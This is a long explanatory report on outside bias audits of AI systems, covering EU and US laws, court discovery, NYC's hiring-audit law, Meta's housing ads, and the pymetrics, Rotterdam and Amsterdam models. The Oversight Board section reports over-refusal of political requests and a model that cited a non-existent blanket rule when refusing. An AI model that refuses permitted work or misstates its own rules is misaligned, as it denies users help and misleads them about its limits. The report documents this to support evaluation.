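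### Audits and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services of all sizes, but only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo yearly audits and give data access to researchers who don't work for a regulator. The Act doesn't apply to a bank's loan model, but these two duties would suit a bias panel.

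Under Article 37, the platform pays for an independent audit and must give the auditor the relevant data and access to its premises. The auditor must respect confidentiality, and the platform publishes the report with sensitive details removed. The audit covers the platform's duties under the Act, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Bias in who sees a job advert is therefore within scope, but it is one topic among many, and nothing requires the auditor to measure a particular gap between groups.

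Article 40 lets approved researchers request data through a national regulator if they study systemic risks and are independent of commercial interests. Kalkar and colleagues consider its procedure a useful precedent for AI evaluators. Researchers must show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate. The platform can ask for changes and propose other data that would serve the purpose. Sensitive material can stay in a controlled "data vault". A panel could use the same procedure to request loan records, but it would not get the model's parameters this way, since the article mainly covers data.

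Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for compulsory outside assessments of general-purpose models too. One of their reasons applies directly to the bank. A large carmaker can require its suppliers to get certified, but small European companies that buy AI from a dominant developer usually have to accept that developer's terms or go without. A legal duty on the developer would spare each customer from negotiating its own right to an audit.

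### US audit laws and bills

In 2026, US states passed several laws on outside AI audits, and members of Congress proposed others. The table draws on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues, which runs to October 2026, and on the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. "Frontier" developers are those that build the most capable models.

| Law or bill | Status | Who must accept an audit | Is bias covered? |
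|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No, only catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody; the state approves qualified auditors | Depends on standards the state has yet to set |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody; auditors must register by 2029 | The law doesn't specify a type of risk |
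| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; companies can volunteer for a pilot | Only if the state's risk standards include it |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody; a commission studies the idea | Not applicable |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody; auditors can apply for a licence | If the auditor chooses it |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers, twice a year | No, only catastrophic risk |
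| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | No, only catastrophic risk |

Of the enacted laws in the table, only Illinois's forces a developer to give auditors access. It also sets rules on what auditors can see, how long records must be kept and what the public can read. But the audit's purpose doesn't include checking for bias, so a discovery that a model rated Black applicants lower would fall outside it. New York City's older law on hiring software requires bias audits, but the newer state laws haven't extended that requirement to AI models in general.

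According to the Transparency Coalition, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or conducting an AI audit in the state without registering. A bias panel would probably have to register, but registration wouldn't entitle it to see anything. Connecticut instead tries an incentive, letting a company that passes verification use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This might persuade a bank to volunteer its model, but the panel should then make sure the bank doesn't also choose what the test covers.

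The federal proposals would create a licensing system for auditors but would not require them to check for discrimination. The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI governance. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a separate draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An unfair lending model could turn away thousands of creditworthy people without coming near that threshold.

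Two federal bills from 2025 cover bias, but both have stalled. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require independent auditors to examine algorithms that could plausibly discriminate in areas such as jobs and credit. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to assess the effects of their own systems and report to the Federal Trade Commission. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

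### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to a general state law against AI bias. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, a 2025 amendment, shows that the attorney general could have required a developer to hand over documentation within 90 days, and that this documentation would have been exempt from the state's open-records law. This would have given one official a limited form of outside-the-box access.

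Legislators replaced the act before it could take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The replacement drops every reference to the term, according to CFO Dive. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists other provisions that were removed, including the duty of care and the requirement for deployers to run risk management programmes. The replacement also drops the yearly impact assessments.

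The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers lending and employment, among other areas. Companies still have to disclose certain information and keep records. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. People can ask for human review after an adverse decision. The company then has 30 days to respond, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*.

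Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, according to the Colorado General Assembly's page *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and courts can divide the blame between developer and deployer. None of this gives anyone a right to audit a model for bias, though the records might help an applicant who sues.

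### Federal purchasing rules on "unbiased AI"

The US government can also ask for evidence as a customer. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, which includes factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, meaning developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. Because the order covers political slant and accuracy, a model could comply and still approve loans at very different rates for different groups.

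The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025. Agencies have to obtain four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained the model, what it is for and where it falls short
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

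An agency that needs more can ask how training choices and hidden instructions affect the model's answers, and what the vendor's own bias tests found. The rules don't require vendors to disclose model weights, and the executive order directed the budget office to avoid demanding them where practicable.

This amounts to some outside-the-box access on top of the black-box access that any customer has. The evidence goes to the agency under its contract, and outsiders get no right to inspect it. Most of it comes from the vendor, so an agency that wants an independent check has to run its own tests or hire someone to run them. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

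The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models. A developer that adjusted a model to close a racial gap might therefore worry about losing federal sales, although the order doesn't repeal any anti-discrimination law.

### Access through the courts

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other through discovery, and a judge can order a company to comply. To protect trade secrets, the judge can issue a protective order, which typically limits the material to certain lawyers and experts and forbids them to use it outside the case. Bias is in scope whenever the claim is about discrimination. But someone has to sue first, and a panel could take part only as an expert for one side or for the court. Experts may never be able to publish what they saw.

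In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening software is more likely to turn down job applicants who are African American, disabled or over 40. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that although employers make the final hires, the court accepted that Workday could be their "agent" because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to its software. A supplier of AI can therefore face discovery itself, at least in employment cases.

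On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled on what Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe three main results:

1. Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret under attorney-client privilege. Its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose of the tests was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege.
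2. Workday did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants, because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand.
3. Workday did have to produce reports and documents about its compliance with federal employment rules. It uses the same AI tools as its customers, so these could show whether it knew about possible disparities.

The second result could easily recur with the bank and its developer. When the plaintiffs demanded the data from Workday's customers, some replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. The judge could only encourage everyone to reach an agreement. HR Dive reported in 2025 that even identifying the customers had taken a special arrangement, in which Workday prepared a list of employers for a third-party administrator.

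In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let discrimination claims under California law proceed but granted other parts of Workday's motion to dismiss, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The rulings so far have settled who can sue and what evidence they get, but not whether the software discriminates.

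The privilege ruling may make companies' internal tests harder to see. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies run their bias testing under the direction of lawyers so that it stays privileged. A panel could still test the software, but it might never learn that the company had found the same gap years earlier. A law requiring companies to file their test results with a regulator would make the privilege harder to defend, since one of the judge's reasons for upholding it was that Workday hadn't filed its results with one.

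## Bias audits and review panels that have been tried

New York City requires employers to publish the kind of test results that Workday kept private. Reviewers elsewhere have relied on a court settlement, a company grant, freedom-of-information requests or a trust that Meta pays into. Their access ranged from public interfaces to source code and whole models.

### New York City's yearly audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department has enforced the law since July 2023. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

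Auditors work mainly from records of the tool's decisions or scores. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software or training data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of auditing under this law, describes two approaches, in which the auditor either tests the system directly or checks evidence from tests the company has run. Checking evidence is more efficient for large companies but makes rubber-stamping easier.

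The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool screens 100 people from each of four groups and selects these numbers:

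| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 46 | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| Women | 46 | 34 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Total | 96 of 200 (48%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 176 of 400 (44%) |

The ratio for women is 40 / 48, or 0.83, and the ratio for Black applicants is the same, so both pass the 80% rule. But the tool selects 34% of Black women and 50% of White men, a ratio of 0.68, which fails. An auditor who tested sex and race only separately would have missed this.

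The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.68 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Like the demographic parity gap, the ratio does not account for whether the applicants were qualified. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this exclusion removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

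### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 to see whether job seekers could find the audits. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

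The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

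The posted results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, for reasons unknown outside the company.

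Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The fine for doing so is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.68 could become evidence in one. This doesn't prove that employers are suppressing bad audits, but a panel should not treat the posted ratios as typical of hiring software.

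Some employers stopped using the tools in response. Columbia News Service reported in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that around 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024, and that the city had brought no enforcement actions. One company in the survey by Wright and colleagues used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

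In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

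The complaints system worked no better. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

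Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The Comptroller concluded that the law would have let DCWP enforce it proactively, although Wright and colleagues had earlier read it as giving the agency no such power.

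### What changed in New York in 2026

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at DCWP. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making a priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he emphasises enforcing existing laws. More inspectors could find missing audits, but they would not give auditors access to a vendor's software.

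Introduction 2602, a bill before the City Council, would go further by requiring third-party validation before a company could market, sell or deploy an AI system. The council discussed it on October 5, 2026, at a hearing on ten AI proposals. EPIC (2026) reports that representatives of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta answered questions under oath, including about catastrophic risk and whether the companies had insurance for it.

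Tomkowitz (2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. He argues that the requirement could work as a system of advance approval and hold back low-risk software, and he wants it limited to clearly defined high-risk uses. He also complains that several proposals would make companies comply with standards that nobody has written yet. Those standards would determine whether validators have to check for bias.

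### Meta's housing ads

Outside researchers bought ads on Facebook and found that Meta's system showed some housing and job ads to audiences that differed greatly by race and sex, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. The US Justice Department later sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, in June 2022, and settled the same day. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads and to let an outside reviewer check the results.

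The Justice Department and Meta together chose the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta had to give Guidehouse any information it needed to verify compliance, and a federal court could settle disputes over what Meta had to disclose. This arrangement was stronger than a typical audit contract because Meta couldn't end the review by refusing a request.

The settlement measures what it calls variance, the difference between the people who were eligible to see an ad and the people who saw it. Suppose an advertiser's chosen audience is 50% women, but women receive 62% of the ad's impressions, meaning the times it appears on a screen. The variance for sex is 12 percentage points. The targets that the Justice Department announced in January 2023 applied to the vast majority of housing ads, and Meta had to meet them by the end of that year:

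| Characteristic | Largest permitted variance | Share of ads that had to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% |

Meta built a program called the Variance Reduction System to meet these targets. While an ad is running, the program compares its audience so far with the eligible audience, then adjusts Meta's bids to show the ad to more people from underrepresented groups. Meta doesn't ask users for their race, so it estimates the racial make-up of each audience from surnames and locations and adds noise to protect privacy. Errors in this method therefore also affect the race target.

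Guidehouse's public reports confirmed that Meta was meeting its targets. But in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), outside researchers Imana, Korolova and Heidemann questioned whether the targets measured the right thing. They ran real ads and found that the program reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

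They also showed that the settlement's terms allow Meta to comply without giving anyone better access to housing ads. The terms count impressions, so showing an ad five times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to five women. Meta could also close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that sees it more. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women from an evenly split audience, showing it to 200 fewer men removes the variance without reaching any more women. Guidehouse could have all the access it needed to verify the agreed figures and still not detect this problem, because it comes from the settlement's terms.

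The settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties or the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or answer a reviewer's questions.

### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics sold a hiring test in which candidates played short computer games. For each employer, it had successful employees play the games and trained a model to identify applicants with similar results. Before release, it checked each model on a separate set of people whose sex and race it knew, and looked for another version if any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8.

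*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of this process by outside auditors from Northeastern University. Pymetrics funded the audit with a research grant of about $104,000 and agreed the scope with the auditors. They got the source code, documentation and data, which is more than auditors usually see under Local Law 144.

The audit covered five questions:

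1. Does the code calculate the fairness test correctly?
2. Do the models use sex or race directly to score candidates?
3. Could someone get a biased model past the test, for example with manipulated data?
4. Do the company's procedures protect against mistakes by its own staff?
5. Are the assumptions behind the test sound?

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had implemented its fairness test properly, and suggested some improvements. They needed the source code to reach this conclusion, because test candidates could have shown whether one employer's model had a gap, but not whether the company ran the same check on every new model or whether an employee could skip it.

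Critics objected to both the payment for the audit and the questions it asked. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* classes the work as a "collaborative audit" by an outside team without safeguards against conflicts of interest. That seems a little harsh, given the limits on payment and editing, but several pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, co-authored the paper reporting the audit.

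A bigger problem is that the audit tested whether pymetrics met its own standard, the 0.8 ratio, and not whether that standard was good enough. It didn't establish whether the games predict success at work or whether they disadvantage disabled candidates, but an employer could easily read "passed an independent audit" as an answer to both questions. The arrangement didn't oblige pymetrics to act on the findings, so the main result was a public account of how its system worked.

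### Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. Journalists at *WIRED* and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the model and published *Inside the Suspicion Machine* in 2023. Neither the city nor Accenture paid them or set their questions. They obtained the model file and documentation through freedom-of-information laws, and also obtained the training data, which covered more than 12,000 people.

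The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, and used 315 pieces of information about a person. With the file, the journalists could invent a welfare recipient, change one detail and recalculate the risk score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score. In principle, anyone who could query the model could have found this, but the city offered no public way to query it.

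Other problems would have been nearly impossible to find from scores. The city recorded caseworkers' comments about people, for instance on their appearance, as 1 if there was a comment and 0 if the field was blank, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Someone who saw only the scores might notice that they varied between caseworkers, but would struggle to work out why. The list of inputs also showed how much subjective and personal information the city was using, which residents could object to even if the scores did not differ between groups.

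Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own audit office criticised the risk of biased results. The journalists later gave a much fuller explanation, but only after the model had scored thousands of people.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed closer investigation. It used 15 characteristics and left out sex, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so people can see how each one affects the score. It paid the consulting firm Deloitte for an outside review and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, most of whom opposed the project.

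The city later opened the project to Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, which published their findings in June 2025. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* describes a first version that wrongly flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch citizens. The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, which largely removed the gap in tests on past cases.

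In 2023, Amsterdam tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

To understand this, the reviewers needed successive versions of the model to see how the developers had changed it. They also needed the results of real investigations, the only way to see who had been flagged wrongly. They could not have predicted the reversal by reading the model, even though it was simple and open. The correction had worked on the old cases, so the pilot is good evidence for retesting a remedy on new ones.

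### The Oversight Board tests language models

The Oversight Board is the closest of these reviewers to a standing panel. Its members rule on disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta must follow their rulings. In July 2026 it published its first evaluation of language models. In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) describes the evaluation as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta.

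Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust managed by separate trustees. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* states that Meta had no role in the research and that Meta's model got the same treatment as the others. The board also commissioned an independent review from the advisory firm Duco Advisors.

The board chose ten models from six companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It had the same black-box access as any paying customer, through the commercial services of Google and Microsoft. In March 2026, it asked the models about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

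Seven prompts asked for a critical protest flyer, a satirical poem, three yes-or-no opinions and two texts involving violence. The board applied each prompt to four leaders or institutions per place and repeated it five times:

7 prompts × 10 places × 4 targets × 10 models × 5 repeats = 14,000 requests

The audit collected 13,524 answers, and the other requests failed for technical reasons. A set of small AI classifiers sorted the answers into refusals and fulfilled requests, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate test sample.

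| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and poems | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Texts involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference for flyers and poems was statistically significant, and the average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Critical flyers and poems refused, permissive places | Critical flyers and poems refused, restrictive places |
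|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but at almost the same rate across places, while Llama 4 Maverick refused only for restrictive places. A panel that looked only at the overall refusal rate would have missed this difference.

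The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and indicated that it could not write one about any political leader. It then wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would probably believe the rule existed.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places. Of the 232 answers that did so, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive places. The advice may have been about protecting protesters and not the government. The board argues that the effect still matters, because someone in Brisbane who wants to protest lawfully against Saudi Arabia may get less help.

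This is harder to judge than a paired loan test, where the applicant's name should make no difference. Protesting is more dangerous in Riyadh than in London, and the models may have had no information that the request came from Australia. The board could test this explanation without deeper access by stating in each prompt that the protest will take place in Brisbane. If the gap disappeared, caution about the user's safety would be a more likely cause than a ban on criticism that the models had learned.

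The comparison also covers only ten places, however many answers the board collected. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, so the legal climate can't fully explain the differences. The board asked its questions only in English, turned off the cloud services' extra safety filters and tested the underlying models, so people who use the companies' chatbots may see different refusal rates.

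The board says it can't determine the cause from outputs. Training data, later training on human preferences and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Checkpoints from before and after each stage of training would help separate the first two, and internal policies or government requests could reveal the third. The board recommends that companies publish how they respond to government pressure and tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. The board has no power over the models, so the companies can ignore this advice.

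### What made a difference

| Case | Who chose the reviewer | Access | Did the main finding need the model itself? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer | Mostly records of outcomes | No | Some employers published audits; others avoided the tools |
| Meta | Meta and the Justice Department | Whatever was needed to verify the targets | No | Meta rebuilt its delivery of housing ads |
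| Pymetrics | The company | Source code, documents and data | Yes, to check the process behind every model | No required change |
| Rotterdam | The journalists themselves | Model file and training data | Yes, because the public could not query it | The city had already stopped using it |
| Amsterdam | The city for Deloitte; the journalists themselves | Model versions and test results | Partly; outcomes of the pilot mattered more | The city ended the project after the pilot |
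| Oversight Board | The board itself | Black-box | No | Recommendations only |

The auditors of pymetrics and Rotterdam's model had the deepest access and explained the most about how a system worked, but their findings led to the least change. Meta made the largest technical change because a court could enforce its settlement. Outsiders had found the problem by buying ads. The settlement's targets were still flawed, because Meta could meet them while fewer people saw the ads.

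New York City's law also has legal force, but employers decide whether it applies to them and the city rarely checked. Amsterdam ended Smart Check without being ordered to, because it had tested the model on real applications before adopting it and was willing to accept a bad result.

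## Who sits on a panel, who pays for it and to whom it answers

Amsterdam accepted a bad result about its own model, but a bank that earns money from its model may be less willing to accept one. A permanent system for bias audits therefore needs rules on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and who sees the findings. Five proposals contain different rules. The oldest developed from audits for discrimination, while the others deal with the safety of the most capable models or with AI risks in general.

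### Five ways to organise audits

Deb Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, proposed an audit oversight board. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the board would certify outside auditors, set standards and oversee the audits. A national database of reported harms would help decide which systems to audit first, and a regulator would get the auditors the data they need. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission, which could also act on the findings. The FTC has no authority over banks, so a banking regulator would have to obtain their records. *Radical Proposal* doesn't say who would pay. Raji and colleagues developed the idea further in *Outsider Oversight* (2022).

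Many of the recent US laws and bills rely instead on independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies licensed to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating licensing from payment. An oversight body would license the organisations, while a separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, choose an organisation for each audit and pay it. Organisations would bid by submitting an audit plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough. The company could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't choose a replacement. The administrator would pay auditors for reaching milestones, such as delivering their evidence, whether or not the model passed.

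The audited company and the oversight body would get the full report. If an audit covered both the bank and the developer, each would see the results for its own system but not the other's secrets. The public would get a short statement of what the auditors tested, the result and its limits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies would fund it through opt-in fees, so a company that expects a bad result might stay out. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and that Congress should make sure those agencies can still oversee private auditors. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so political pressure could affect its choice of auditors even if it never ran a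 test itself.

Brundage and colleagues want private companies and non-profits to do the audits, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, that could withdraw their accreditation. Company boards and executives would get the full audit reports, as would regulators in some cases, and everyone else would get a summary. The proposal defines four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A bias panel could use similar labels, because a 3-point gap is less reliable when it's measured in records that a bank selected than in a random sample.

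The smallest design is a confidential panel for NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes five to seven members with fixed three-year terms. The members would inspect the secret evidence behind safety claims in submitted papers, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with any caveats. Organisations that already handle sensitive material would host the reviews and pay the members, with the conference's foundation as a fallback. Researchers have a reason to cooperate because they want their papers published, but a bank would need a different incentive or a legal duty.

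| Design | Who chooses the auditors | Who pays | Main weakness for a bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit oversight board | Certified outsiders put themselves forward | Not settled in 2021 | It needs a regulator willing to share its access |
| Licensed verification organisations | Fund administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | Many of the necessary bodies don't exist yet |
| Federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Companies, through voluntary fees | Companies can stay out |
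| Private auditors with assurance levels | Mostly the company, on standard terms | Mostly the company, until other models are ready | Discrimination is not one of its main risk categories |
| Confidential panel | The conference | Host organisations | It only checks evidence that others produced |

### When the company chooses its auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and the ratings did not reflect the real risk.

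Shopping around can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of missing a bias in the bank's model. If somebody else assigns one of them at random, the model passes 20% of the time. If the bank can hire all five and publish only the best report, the chance of getting at least one pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

This assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently. The unposted audits in New York City suggest that a company may not need a second opinion to hide a bad result.

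The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also lets companies choose. President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and deals with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, not bias.

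The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work before the standards exist. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026), so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is easy to check because the accord is two pages long.

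### Other ways to lose independence

An auditor may also sell advice to the company it audits. If the same firm designed a bank's fairness checks and then audited them, it would have to criticise its own work to report a problem. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want to stop verification organisations from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate.

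Such a ban could matter for large consulting firms, which both build and assess AI systems. Accenture built the first version of Rotterdam's welfare model, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on evaluation. A review panel could still recommend safeguards under a ban. It could describe the problem and the evidence that would show the bank had fixed it, as long as no member earned money from the repair.

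Evaluators may soften their reports if they need a company's permission to return. METR's researchers acknowledged this pressure after their inquiry at OpenAI. Personal ties can have a similar effect. Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often know the same people and think about AI risks in similar ways. An auditor with no financial interest in a company could still overlook the biases that its employees miss.

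Meta's Oversight Board is better protected than most panels. A trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end a contract early. The trust began with $130 million for six years. However, Meta adds money from time to time, and the board can't continue indefinitely if Meta stops.

Google announced the eight members of its AI ethics council on March 26, 2019, including the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4. Fixed terms and outside funding, which the council lacked, might have let it survive the dispute, though they would not have settled whether she should have been appointed.

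### When a government directs the panel

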